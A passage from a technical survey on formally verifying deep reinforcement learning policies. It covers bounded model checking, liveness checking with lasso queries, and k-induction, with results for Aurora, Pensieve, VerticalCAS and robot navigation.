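| Decima | Job scheduling in a cluster | 48 |
| Unnamed | Database query optimisation | 50 |
| Unnamed | Ordering of compiler phases | 68 |
| Unnamed | Resource allocation | 96 |
| Unnamed | Device placement | 320 |
| Pensieve | Video streaming | 384 |
| NeuroCuts | Packet classification | 1,024 |
| AuTO | Traffic optimisation | 1,200 |
| NEO | Database query optimisation | about 1,500 |
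| Placeto | Device placement | twice the number of inputs |

Ten copies of Aurora have 480 neurons, whereas ten copies of NEO have about 15,000. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that these networks can be small because experts choose their inputs. A policy that receives a delay ratio has less to compute than one that receives a camera image. Expert-chosen inputs also make it easier to write requirements about conditions such as heavy packet loss, and to describe how an action changes the next observation.

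Verifiers are still tested on networks for computer systems. The 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues included networks for video streaming and databases. Some of its properties compare two inputs and require the larger input to produce the larger output. Two copies of a network can also express these properties, with a comparison of the inputs in place of a transition relation.

### Mixed-integer programs and branching environments

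A group at Imperial College London developed unrolling in parallel, with a different kind of solver. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, translate the policy and its environment into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets one variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z between ℓ and h and output r, the constraints are

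r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ hδ, r ≤ z − ℓ(1 − δ).

The solver chooses whether the neuron is active (δ = 1) or inactive (δ = 0). If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force r = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0.

Akintunde and colleagues consider non-deterministic environments, where the same state and action can lead to up to a fixed number b of next states. The possible futures therefore form a tree. They state requirements on this tree in a bounded version of computation tree logic (CTL), in which AXᵏφ means that φ holds after k steps on every path and EXᵏφ means that φ holds after k steps on at least one path.

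They compare two ways of searching the tree for a violation. The monolithic encoding is a single program with extra integer variables that select one of the b successors at each step. The compositional encoding uses a separate, smaller program for each sequence of k successors. These bᵏ programs are independent, so several processors can solve them in parallel and stop as soon as one finds a violation.

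The experiment uses VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot once per second to climb, descend or hold course to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine networks with 100 hidden neurons each, and the previous advice determines which one runs next. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it. The vertical separation must exceed 100 feet after k seconds, whichever of three accelerations the pilot chooses each second. At the slowest descent, 19.5 feet per second, this requirement holds for every k from 1 to 6. The proofs took the following times in seconds, with eight worker processes in the parallel runs.

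| k | Separate programs | Monolithic | Separate, in sequence | Separate, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.039 | 0.728 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.399 | 5.392 | 2.901 |
| 3 | 27 | 23.33 | 26.06 | 10.67 |
| 4 | 81 | over 2 hours | 109.9 | 39.58 |
| 5 | 243 | over 2 hours | 433.5 | 145.6 |
| 6 | 729 | over 2 hours | 2,174 | 797.4 |

From the second step on, each further step multiplied the time for the separate programs by roughly four or five. The monolithic program grew steadily, from 3,190 constraints at k = 1 to 22,116 at k = 6, but its solving time grew much faster. The separate programs did better here, but they won't necessarily do better elsewhere, because a solver's speed on the monolithic program depends heavily on how tightly the encoding bounds each variable.

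Violations were usually faster to find than proofs. At a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the parallel method took 1.7 seconds to find one at k = 3. In this violation, the system advises the pilot each second to climb, and the pilot complies with the gentlest permitted acceleration, but the separation still shrinks to 97.7 feet.

For some advice, the real pilot may choose any acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity, but the model includes only the two ends of this range and its midpoint. Every violation found in the model is possible, though an UNSAT answer does not strictly rule out violations when the pilot accelerates at some other value in the range. The permissive relations in whiRL avoid this gap.

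Later work has increasingly used bound propagation instead of mixed-integer encodings. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that unrolls the loop into one graph with a copy of the policy and linear bounds on the environment for each step. CLIPPER can express the bounds on later states in terms of the initial state, which avoids the kind of widening that interval arithmetic causes. It can also split neurons in any copy of the policy, or split the range of a state at any step. To save time, it first bounds each step separately, and bounds the linked steps together only where the separate bounds are too imprecise.

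For a cruise controller over 50 steps, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds, while OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which use mixed-integer programs, took 12 and 111 seconds. For a unicycle robot over 50 steps, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly 66 minutes and OVERTVerify four and a half hours. Fifty steps are far more than whiRL managed for Aurora, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. No tool in the study, including CLIPPER, could solve two of the twelve test cases, a quadrotor over 50 steps and a docking spacecraft over 40.

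### UNSAT at k covers only k steps

An UNSAT answer for k steps does not rule out a violation at step k + 1. Suppose the vehicle again starts between 5 and 10 without a current, and must never come closer to the target than 1.75. The smallest possible distance is 3 after one step and 2 after two, so the queries for one and two steps are UNSAT. After three steps, a vehicle that started at 5 is at 1.5, so the query is SAT.

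VerticalCAS shows the same effect in a more realistic setting. At the descent of 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart after one and two seconds, whatever the pilot does. The violation appears only in the third second. The separation is sufficient again from the fourth second to the sixth, so checking only the sixth second would also have missed the violation.

Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as far as time permits. If a violation exists at some finite depth, this procedure eventually finds it, given enough time and memory. If there is none, every round returns UNSAT and the procedure never terminates on its own. Amir and colleagues therefore list the inability to prove properties as a drawback of bounded model checking. The exception is a safety property like Aurora's, which needs only one copy of the network.

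No algorithm can remove the limit on k for all policies. Akintunde and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether a policy in a piecewise-linear environment eventually reaches a given set of states, even if the environment is deterministic. Their proof builds a closed loop that simulates a Turing machine. The loop's state contains the machine's internal state, the symbol it is reading, and two real numbers whose digits record the rest of its tape. Each step of the loop carries out one step of the machine, so the loop reaches the target set exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

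Because the loop is deterministic and has a single initial state, an algorithm that could always decide whether the target is never reached would also solve the halting problem. The result therefore applies to safety as well as liveness. It assumes numbers with unlimited digits. No real controller stores such numbers, but verifiers use the same idealisation.

Safety becomes decidable again when the number of steps has a fixed bound. Deciding whether a violating run exists is then NP-complete, as it is for a single application of the network. Methods such as k-induction can still prove some policies safe for runs of every length, but no method can succeed on all policies.

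## Why liveness is harder than safety

An unrolled query with enough copies of the policy can contain a whole safety violation, but no finite number of copies can contain a liveness violation, because it is an endless run. A liveness query therefore has to describe the violation indirectly.

### Searching for a loop

The usual description is a lasso, a finite run that ends in a state it has already visited. The name comes from its shape, a stem followed by a loop. A system that can go round the loop once can go round it forever, which makes the run endless. Eliyahu and colleagues search for lassos with the following query, where G(x) means "x is a good state":

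∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

A liveness query uses the same chain of k linked states as a safety query. A safety query requires only that one of the k states be bad, while a liveness query requires that none of them be good and that the last equal an earlier one. These are still linear conditions joined by "and" and "or", so the verifier needs no changes.

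Suppose the vehicle can start at any distance in [0, 10] and its goal is a distance of 0.5 or less. At a distance of 0.8 its speed is zero, so x₁ = x₂ = 0.8 satisfies the query for k = 2. The answer is SAT, and it is conclusive because a vehicle that starts at 0.8 stays there forever.

### Finite systems

If a system has finitely many states, it is enough to search for lassos. An infinite run through n states must repeat a state within its first n + 1 entries. Cutting the run at the first repetition leaves a lasso made of states from that run, so if the run never reaches a good state, neither does the lasso. The lasso query with k = n + 1 therefore finds a violation if one exists, and UNSAT proves the property.

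Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, used this fact to turn any liveness question about a finite system into a safety question. They add two things to the state:

- a storage slot, into which the system may copy its current state once, at any moment;
- a flag, which switches on when a good state occurs and then stays on.

A state of the extended system is bad if it equals the stored copy while the flag is off. The model checker tries every moment for storing the copy, so it reaches a bad state exactly when the original system has a lasso without a good state. In one of the paper's examples, a counter runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, and the goal is −1. If the system stores the initial 0, the counter returns to 0 four steps later with the flag still off, which violates safety.

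Translating liveness into safety enlarges the state space. A system with n states grows to as many as 2n(n + 1), because the slot can be empty or hold any of the n states. Biere and colleagues tried the translation on the protocol that FireWire devices use to elect a leader. With four devices, it cut the number of search iterations from 129 to 36 but raised the running time from 357 to 1,376 seconds. This slowdown is significant, but it hardly makes liveness a different kind of problem, and Biere and colleagues concluded that only experiments or new complexity results could justify treating liveness separately. This seems right for finite systems, but DRL policies pose a problem because their states are real-valued.

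### Runs that never repeat

Let the vehicle start between 5 and 10 instead, again with a goal of 0.5 or less. From an initial distance d₀, the distance after n steps is

1 + (d₀ − 1)/2ⁿ.

This is always greater than 1, so the vehicle never reaches the goal from any of its initial distances, and the liveness property is false. The lasso query for k = 3 involves the distances d₀, (d₀ + 1)/2 and (d₀ + 3)/4. The last equals one of the others only if d₀ = 1, which lies outside [5, 10], so the query is UNSAT. Any two distances in the run are equal only if d₀ = 1, so every other lasso query is also UNSAT, even though every run violates the property.

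The lasso queries are also UNSAT for the goal of 2 or less, which the vehicle always reaches within four steps, so they give the same answers for a true property and a false one. Bounded model checking for safety does not have this problem, because if a violation exists, some finite k is large enough to expose it. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a liveness violation can be an endless run without a loop, and that bounded model checking cannot detect such runs. They leave these runs to future work.

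Treating nearly equal states as equal when checking for loops produces false alarms. Suppose the goal is a distance of 1.001 or less, and two distances count as equal if they differ by less than 0.01. The run from 10 moves from 1.0176 to 1.0088 between its ninth and tenth steps, which would count as a loop even though the run reaches the goal at step 14.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the argument about finite systems does apply to actual hardware. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the run from 10 rounds to exactly 1 at step 56 and repeats that value from then on. But a verifier that models states as real numbers will not find this loop, and the number of possible machine states is far too large to use as k.

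Loops are not the only endless runs with a finite description. Leike and Heizmann (2016), in *Geometric Nontermination Arguments*, study programs that never stop, and one of their examples halves a number a for as long as a is positive. With a = d − 1, this is the vehicle. They describe such a run by a starting point, a first step and a factor by which each step changes. For the vehicle starting at 10, these are 10, −4.5 and 0.5, and the distance after n steps is

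10 − 4.5 · (1 + 0.5 + … + 0.5ⁿ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets stays below 2, so the distance stays above 1. Three numbers are enough to refute the liveness property.

Leike and Heizmann prove that, in a large class of linear loops, every loop that can run forever has a description of this kind, sometimes as a sum of several series. Two restrictions limit the result's use for policies. A ReLU policy in a linear environment behaves like a linear loop only while no neuron switches between active and inactive. The proof also assumes that the loop may start in any state. Under that assumption the vehicle could start at 1 and stay there, but the initial distances [5, 10] exclude that point, and Leike and Heizmann note that a central step of their argument fails in such cases.

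Other researchers have tried to extend the finite methods to infinite systems, including Schuppan and Biere (2005) in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking for Infinite State Spaces*. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) proves that lassos suffice for one class of infinite systems, which models fault-tolerant distributed algorithms. Such results need a separate proof for each class.

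For ordinary programs with unbounded integer variables, current tools use different methods to search for proofs and refutations. *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis* (Rosarius et al., 2026) presents MoAT, which tries to prove a property with ranking functions and to refute it by finding a cycle of program locations that the program can follow forever, even if its variables never return to the same values. In tests of four properties on each of 318 C programs, MoAT settled 1,222 of the 1,272 cases, with 291 proofs and 931 refutations, and took an average of 0.78 seconds per settled case. The general problem is undecidable, so no tool can settle every case, and MoAT's results on these programs may not carry over to neural networks.

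### Counters and bounded liveness

Lasso queries also miss violations when the state includes a clock or a step counter, because no state can occur twice. For example, one of Pensieve's inputs counts down the remaining video chunks, so every lasso query is UNSAT even if the policy makes the same bad choice throughout the video.

Eliyahu and colleagues therefore drop the loop and ask for a long stretch without a good state. They call this bounded liveness:

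∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The designer chooses l and k. The policy has the first l − 1 states to settle, and a run is a violation if no state from xₗ to xₖ is good.

A violation of bounded liveness is weaker evidence than a lasso, because the run may reach a good state one step later. The vehicle with initial distances [5, 10], a goal of 2 or less, and l = 1 is an example. For k = 4 the answer is SAT, with the run 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125, but the next distance is 1.5625, which meets the goal. For k = 5 the answer is UNSAT, meaning that no violation exists.

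That UNSAT answer proves that the vehicle reaches the goal in at most four steps, which is stronger than the original property that it eventually reaches the goal. A run that violates the bound may still satisfy the original property by reaching the goal later. Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, bounded liveness is a safety property, since a finite run can violate it.

Neither kind of query settles the false property that the vehicle eventually comes within 0.5 of the target. The lasso queries are always UNSAT and the bounded queries are SAT for every k, so the designer sees longer and longer runs that miss the goal, but no proof that a run can miss it forever. Some true liveness properties also have no bound on the number of steps needed. If the vehicle could start at any distance, it would still always come within 2 of the target, but it would need m steps from a distance of 1 +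 2ᵐ, so no single k is enough for every starting distance.

### Assumptions about the environment

Aurora's liveness requirement is that it eventually raises its sending rate if excellent network conditions persist. Without that condition, the verifier would find a counterexample in which the network loses half of all packets forever. A sensible controller should never raise its rate on such a network, so the counterexample would give no information about the policy's quality.

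Eliyahu and colleagues build the condition into the definition of a good state. A state is good unless its 30 inputs describe excellent conditions and the output is zero or negative, so every state on a lasso has excellent conditions. A run also satisfies the requirement as soon as conditions deteriorate, even if the policy has done nothing useful by then.

A hostile environment can keep the vehicle from ever reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is a position of 2 or less, and a current can push the vehicle back by anything between 0 and 1 in each step. The run 5, 3, 3 is then a lasso. There is no current in the first step, but in the second a current of 1 cancels the vehicle's speed of 1, so the vehicle stays at 3 and can repeat this step forever. If the real current never exceeds 0.25, this loop is spurious. Every over-approximation risks introducing such loops.

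A designer who cannot assume that good conditions last may still be able to assume that they keep coming back. Such an assumption, that some event happens infinitely often, is called a fairness assumption. Suppose the current may be as strong as 1 but stops for a step again and again. The vehicle then always reaches its goal:

1. Whatever the current does, the distance is below 5 after two steps.
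2. The next step without a current takes the vehicle below 3, and no later current can push it back to 3.
3. The next step without a current after that takes it below 2.

In a lasso query, fairness adds the condition that the event occurs at least once within the loop. The loop at distance 3 doesn't meet this condition because the current never stops there. Biere and colleagues handle fairness the same way, with an extra flag for each assumption. In their example, two tasks each count to 7 but only one can move at a time, so both are sure to finish only if each keeps getting its turn.

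### Results for Aurora and Pensieve

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties of Aurora in 2021. "Heavy losses" means that at least half of the packets are lost while delays stay close to the minimum.

| Conditions | Aurora should | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | eventually change its rate | Liveness | No violation found for k up to 10 |
| Excellent | eventually raise its rate | Liveness | Violated at k = 2 |
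| Heavy losses | lower its rate in the next step | Safety | Violated at k = 1 |
| Heavy losses | eventually lower its rate | Liveness | No violation found for k up to 8; time-out at 9 and 10 |

The counterexample at k = 2 is serious because Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there, even though the network is in excellent condition. The sending rate is not one of the policy's 30 inputs, so the state can repeat while the rate is still falling. If the state included the rate, the run could not form a loop until the rate reached the minimum. The same behaviour does not violate the requirement to change the rate eventually, because the rate changes as it falls.

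Under heavy losses, Aurora sometimes keeps its sending rate when it should lower it, but whiRL found no short loop in which it does so forever. The queries for this liveness property were the slowest for Aurora, taking from seconds at small k to more than 24 hours at k = 9. The UNSAT answers rule out only loops that close within eight states, not longer loops or runs that never repeat. Later that year, Amir and colleagues returned to the same four properties with k-induction, and their results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones.

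For Pensieve, the whiRL team checked two bounded liveness properties for every k from 2 to 8. One requires that Pensieve not stream a whole video at the lowest resolution when chunks arrive faster than they play. Pensieve violates this property for every k tested. At k = 8, the counterexample is a 36-second video in which Pensieve picks the lowest resolution for every chunk after the first, which was already downloaded. This is more convincing than most bounded violations because the video has ended, so Pensieve cannot pick a higher resolution later.

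The other property covers the opposite case, in which chunks arrive slowly and the player has only one chunk in reserve. Pensieve should not keep choosing higher resolutions in these conditions, and whiRL found no violation. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward function explains the difference. It penalises interruptions heavily, which trains the policy to be cautious on a slow connection but gives it less incentive to use a fast one.

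Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora's policy after each of seven training episodes and found that more training did not help. The two properties without a known violation already passed after the first episode, and the other two failed every time. The researchers warn against using their results to judge the published systems, because they modified the policies to suit the verifier and some of the real systems have manual rules that override the network in situations like these.

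### Robots caught in turning loops

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) later used lasso queries to find loops in policies that had done very well in training. They had trained the policies to steer the Turtlebot 3, a small research robot, to a target without a map. Each policy receives seven laser distance readings, taken 30° apart, and the angle and distance to the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and chooses between a step forward, a 30° turn to the left and a 30° turn to the right.

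The obvious liveness property is that the robot eventually reaches the target. But without a map, the current readings do not determine what the lasers will measure after a step forward, so the team could not write a useful transition relation for that move. They settled for the weaker property that the robot never gets stuck turning on the spot.

Turning is much easier to describe. The turning angle equals the spacing of the lasers, so each turn shifts the readings by one place and adds a single new one. Turning also avoids the problem of real-valued states, because a right turn followed by a left turn restores exactly the same readings, as do twelve turns in the same direction. The team searched for alternating loops with two copies of the policy and for full left or right cycles with twelve. In each case, they required the robot to have at least one free direction, so that turning forever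 would clearly be a mistake.

The evaluation covered 780 policies, 260 from each of three common training algorithms: DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. Each policy had succeeded in at least 96% of its attempts during training. The table shows how many policies violated each property, how many satisfied it, and how many queries ended without a result.

| Loop | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 260 / 0 / 0 | 145 / 115 / 0 | 214 / 45 / 1 |
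| Left cycle | 56 / 77 / 127 | 5 / 185 / 70 | 26 / 198 / 36 |
| Right cycle | 56 / 61 / 143 | 120 / 97 / 43 | 30 / 198 / 32 |

Queries with two copies of the network usually took minutes, while those with twelve usually took hours. Almost 30% of the twelve-copy queries reached the 12-hour time limit. The team reproduced some of the faulty behaviour on a physical robot, so that behaviour was not an artefact of the encoding.

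In the table, a turn counted only if its score beat the other actions' scores by a fixed margin, so a policy that satisfied a property may still have loops in which the choice is close. Reinforce and PPO produce policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the input, but the team made them deterministic for the study. The original policies might leave such a loop by chance.

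The study's main purpose was to choose among policies that looked equally good. The team checked three collision-safety properties as well as the three loop properties, making 4,680 queries in all. It found that 752 policies violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties, which left only two policies, both trained with PPO. A gradient-based attack would have filtered policies with less compute, but it found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations the verifier found, and the team considered such attacks unsuitable for loops over several steps.

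To decide between the last two policies, Amir, Corsi and colleagues used further queries to find how close an obstacle could be before the robot would no longer move forward. One policy would move forward with an obstacle just over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other would not if the obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres. They preferred the first because a robot that stays too far from obstacles may never reach a target next to one. This would also be a liveness failure, but the loop queries cannot detect it.

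## Proving properties of endless runs by k-induction

In bounded model checking, every sequence in the query must begin in an initial state. k-induction removes that requirement, so the verifier searches for short sequences of states that could occur anywhere in a run. If the verifier shows that a certain kind of sequence is impossible, no run of any length can contain one. The queries use the same chain of policy copies as before.

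### Safety: a base case and a step case

For a safety property, k-induction needs two queries. The base case is the bounded query for k states, which checks that no run reaches a bad state among its first k states. The step case is

∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

A solution is a sequence of k states that are not bad, followed by a bad state. The first state can be any state, including one that no run reaches.

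If both queries are UNSAT, the property holds for runs of every length. Suppose instead that some run reaches a bad state. By the base case, at least k good states come before the first bad one. The last k of these, followed by the bad state, would satisfy the step-case query, but that query is UNSAT.

Suppose the vehicle starts at a distance between 5 and 10 from the target and must never get closer than 1. With k = 1, the base case is UNSAT because no initial distance is below 1. The step case is also UNSAT, because a vehicle at distance d ≥ 1 moves to distance (d + 1)/2, which is also at least 1. These two small queries prove that the property holds at every step of an endless run.

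Some properties need a larger k. Suppose the vehicle starts between 5.5 and 6.5 and its sensor fails at distances from 4 to 5, so no step may end there. For k = 1, the step case is SAT, with a move from 8 to 4.5 as the counterexample. This is a false alarm, since a vehicle that starts at 6.5 or less never reaches 8. For k = 2, the sequence needs another state before 8, but the only distance that leads to 8 is 15, which lies outside [0, 10]. Every other distance from which the vehicle could step into the blind spot can also be reached only from outside [0, 10], so the step case is UNSAT. The base case is also UNSAT, because the first distance lies between 5.5 and 6.5 and the second between 3.25 and 3.75. A larger k can help because many unreachable states have no long sequence of states leading to them.

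The base case is still necessary. If the vehicle could start anywhere between 5.5 and 8, the step case for k = 2 would remain UNSAT, but the run from 8 would enter the blind spot immediately.

In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) implement both queries in a tool called Reinfier, which makes k copies of the policy for the base case and k + 1 for the step case. A SAT answer to the step case is inconclusive, and the usual response is to increase k. This doesn't help if an unreachable state can follow itself and can also lead to a bad state, because the step case is then SAT for every k.

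### Liveness: ruling out long stretches without a good state

The tool whiRL 2.0, by Amir and colleagues, applies the same idea to liveness with a single query:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The k-induction query is the lasso query without the requirements that the sequence start in an initial state and contain a loop. A solution is any sequence of k states in which each state can follow the one before it and none is good. If there is no solution, every k consecutive states of every run include a good one. The proof needs no separate base case because the query already covers sequences that begin in an initial state.

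An UNSAT result proves more than that a run eventually reaches a good state. It shows that the first good state is among the first k states and that good states keep recurring. Amir and colleagues define liveness as this recurrence, so a run violates it if only finitely many of its states are good. This definition suits Aurora, because raising the sending rate once is not enough if the network stays idle for hours. But if a robot should deliver a parcel and then park, the parked states are not good and can follow one another forever, so the query is SAT for every k even if the robot always delivers. The designer then has to add a flag that records the delivery and count every later state as good.

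For the vehicle with a goal of 2 or less and initial distances in [0, 10], the results are as follows.

| k | Lasso query | k-induction query | Starting distances that give k states without a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNSAT | SAT | above 2 |
| 2 | UNSAT | SAT | above 3 |
| 3 | UNSAT | SAT | above 5 |
| 4 | UNSAT | SAT | above 9 |
| 5 | UNSAT | UNSAT | above 17, so none |

Five consecutive distances above 2 would require a start above 17, so the property holds. The lasso queries alone could not have shown this.

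The table also shows how whiRL 2.0 proceeds. For each k, it first runs the bounded query. If the answer is SAT, it has refuted the property and stops. Otherwise it runs the k-induction query and stops with a proof if the answer is UNSAT. If neither query proves or refutes the property, it increases k by one and repeats both, until it reaches a time limit.

Whether a proof exists can depend on the environment model. The current of up to 1 could hold the vehicle at a distance of 3, so the k-induction query is SAT for every k. If the designer can justify limiting the current to 0.25, a vehicle at distance d will next be at a distance of at most 0.5d + 0.75. Starting from 10, it can then have five distances above 2, but six would require a start above 17.5, so the query is UNSAT at k = 6.

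### When some k must succeed

A property can be true and still have no k-induction proof. If the vehicle could start at any distance, it would always come within 2 of the target, but no fixed number of steps would be enough for every start. The k-induction query would then be SAT and the lasso query UNSAT for every k, so whiRL 2.0 would alternate between them until the time limit. A ranking function can prove such a property because it allows more steps from a more distant start.

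Unreachable states cause the same problem within a bounded interval. Suppose the vehicle starts between 5 and 10 and its goal is a distance between 1 and 2, which it always reaches. But a vehicle at 0.8 would stand still forever outside the goal, so the sequence 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, … satisfies the query for every k. The safety proof above showed that a vehicle starting between 5 and 10 never comes closer than 1, so the designer can add the constraint d ≥ 1 to every state in the query, and k = 5 is UNSAT again.

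Amir and colleagues do not say when increasing k is certain to work. The following condition is derived here, by a standard compactness argument, and does not come from their paper. The k-induction query is UNSAT for some k if all of these hold:

- The state space is compact, which for lists of real numbers means closed and bounded.
- The transition relation is closed. If a series of permitted transitions converges, its limit is also a permitted transition.
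- The set of states that are not good is closed.
- No endless run avoids the good states, whichever state it starts from, reachable or not.

To prove this, suppose the first three conditions hold but the query is SAT for every k. Then for every k there is a sequence of k linked states, none of them good.

1. The first states of these sequences all lie in a closed and bounded set, so infinitely many of the sequences have first states that converge to some state y₁.
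2. Among those sequences, infinitely many have second states that converge to some y₂. Repeating this gives y₃, y₄ and so on without end.
3. Each yᵢ is a limit of states that are not good. That set is closed, so yᵢ is not good either.
4. Each pair (yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) is a limit of permitted transitions, so it is a permitted transition.

The sequence y₁, y₂, y₃, … is therefore an endless run without a good state, which the fourth condition rules out. The fourth condition is also necessary, because the first k states of any such run satisfy the query for k.

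The requirement that the transition relation be closed is easy to overlook, but without it k-induction can fail even when every run reaches the goal. For example, suppose a system's state is a number from 0 to 1, and the goal is a number above ½. Each step doubles a positive number, up to a maximum of 1, but takes 0 straight to 1. Every run reaches the goal, but a run from 1/2ᵏ spends its first k states at ½ or below, so the query is SAT for every k. This happens because the jump at 0 keeps the relation from being closed. Positive numbers closer to 0 need more steps to reach the goal, with no upper limit, although 0 itself needs only one.

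ReLU networks are continuous, so they do not introduce such jumps by themselves. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action does jump where two scores are equal, but the relation is closed if it permits either action in a tie. Strict inequalities can also define sets that are not closed, such as the vehicle's states above 2. Replacing "above 2" with "2 or above" fixes this, and k = 5 still works.

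Aurora's requirement for excellent network conditions meets the first three conditions, at least for the states that matter. The measurements lie in closed intervals, the output is at most zero, and consecutive inputs must agree on their shared history. So either some k gives a proof or an endless violation exists in the model. Under heavy losses the sending ratio has no upper limit, so the argument applies only if the designer sets one. Even where it applies, the argument doesn't show how large k must be.

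### The proofs of 2021

Aurora is unusual in that every state is a possible initial state. Any sequence that satisfies the k-induction query therefore starts where a real run could start, which rules out unreachable starting points, the most common source of false alarms. Only the permissive transition relation can still cause false alarms.

Amir and colleagues reported proofs of two liveness properties:

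- If excellent conditions persist, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. The query was UNSAT for k = 2, after a few seconds.
- If heavy losses persist while delays stay low, Aurora eventually lowers its rate. The query was UNSAT for k = 5, after about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer.

Taken at face value, these results are much stronger than the informal properties. Aurora would raise its rate at least once in every two decisions on an idle network and lower it at least once in every five decisions on a lossy one. The second query contains only 240 hidden neurons. To reduce the search, whiRL 2.0 tightens the bounds on each neuron and uses the overlap between consecutive inputs.

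The Pensieve proof is narrower than its description suggests. The requirement was that Pensieve lower its resolution when chunks arrive slowly. Amir and colleagues treated it as a safety property, because every video ends, and proved it with k = 1 in about 20 minutes. The formal version in their appendix has several restrictions:

- All eight past chunks took the same time to download. This time is between 4 and 15 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds, while a chunk plays for 4 seconds.
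- The player has exactly 4 seconds of video in reserve.
- The previous chunk had the second-lowest resolution.
- A violation occurs only if Pensieve gives the highest of the six resolutions at least as high a score as every other.

The proof shows that Pensieve does not jump from the second-lowest resolution to the highest under these conditions, but it does not rule out Pensieve choosing the second-highest. The earlier result by Eliyahu and colleagues covers fewer steps but uses a stricter requirement, which counts any choice above the lowest resolution as undesirable.

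### Conflicting results for Aurora

The two Aurora proofs are inconsistent with other published results. Yang and colleagues checked the same four properties with Reinfier in 2024, and the table compares all three sets of results.

| Conditions | Aurora should | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | eventually change its rate | No violation up to k = 10 | – | Proven |
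| Excellent | eventually raise its rate | Violated at k = 2 | Proven at k = 2 | Falsified |
| Heavy losses | lower its rate in the next step | Violated at k = 1 | – | Falsified |
| Heavy losses | eventually lower its rate | No violation up to k = 8 | Proven at k = 5 | Falsified |

The mistake that whiRL's developers have acknowledged concerns the last row. Yang and colleagues report that their tool falsified this property, which whiRL had reported as proven. They attribute the difference to an incorrect encoding of the property in whiRL, which they do not describe, and write that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake after hearing from them. The k = 5 proof, claimed only in the 2021 paper on whiRL 2.0, is therefore very doubtful. Yang and colleagues refer to a mistake in the developers' "papers", in the plural, so the earlier failure to find a violation up to k = 8 may be wrong for the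 same reason.

In the second row, the two whiRL papers contradict each other. A loop without a good state makes the k-induction query SAT for every k, because a run can repeat the loop as often as needed. If Aurora can keep lowering its rate in a loop under excellent conditions, the query for k = 2 must be SAT. The counterexample and the proof cannot both be correct for the same network and the same definition of excellent conditions.

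One possible explanation is that the 2021 proof concerned a different property. Amir and colleagues describe their two results as properties that the first version of whiRL had formulated but could not verify. That fits the first and last rows of the table, where the earlier search had found no violation, but not the second row, where it had found one. However, their appendix clearly requires a positive output, which means raising the rate and not merely changing it. They may also have used a differently trained network, or a narrower definition of excellent conditions, since the appendix leaves the width of the intervals as a parameter.

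Yang and colleagues list the second property as falsified by both tools and do not discuss the k = 2 proof. Their own results are hard to interpret because their liveness formula, as printed, requires all states in a violating sequence to be different, so it excludes loops instead of searching for them. A violation is then a sequence of k different states, none of them good, and a run might still reach a good state afterwards. Such a sequence would refute the k = 5 proof if it had at least five states, but they do not give its length. Their table also lists whiRL's result for the first property as "proven", although the earlier paper reported only that it had found no violation up to k = 10.

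The main evidence against the proof in the last row is therefore the acknowledgement by whiRL's developers, which is known only from Yang and colleagues' account. A counterexample and a second tool's result contradict the proof in the second row. Anyone with the network and the inputs could easily check the counterexample by running the policy on those inputs and seeing whether the output is ever positive.

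Reinfier also searched for the point at which the last property begins to hold. With an upper limit of 100 on the sending ratio, Aurora eventually lowers its rate if every recent ratio is at least 50.11, or about 98% packet loss. The original requirement started at a ratio of 2, or 50% loss. Raising the lower limit also leaves less room for losses to fluctuate, so this result doesn't show that higher losses alone make the property hold.

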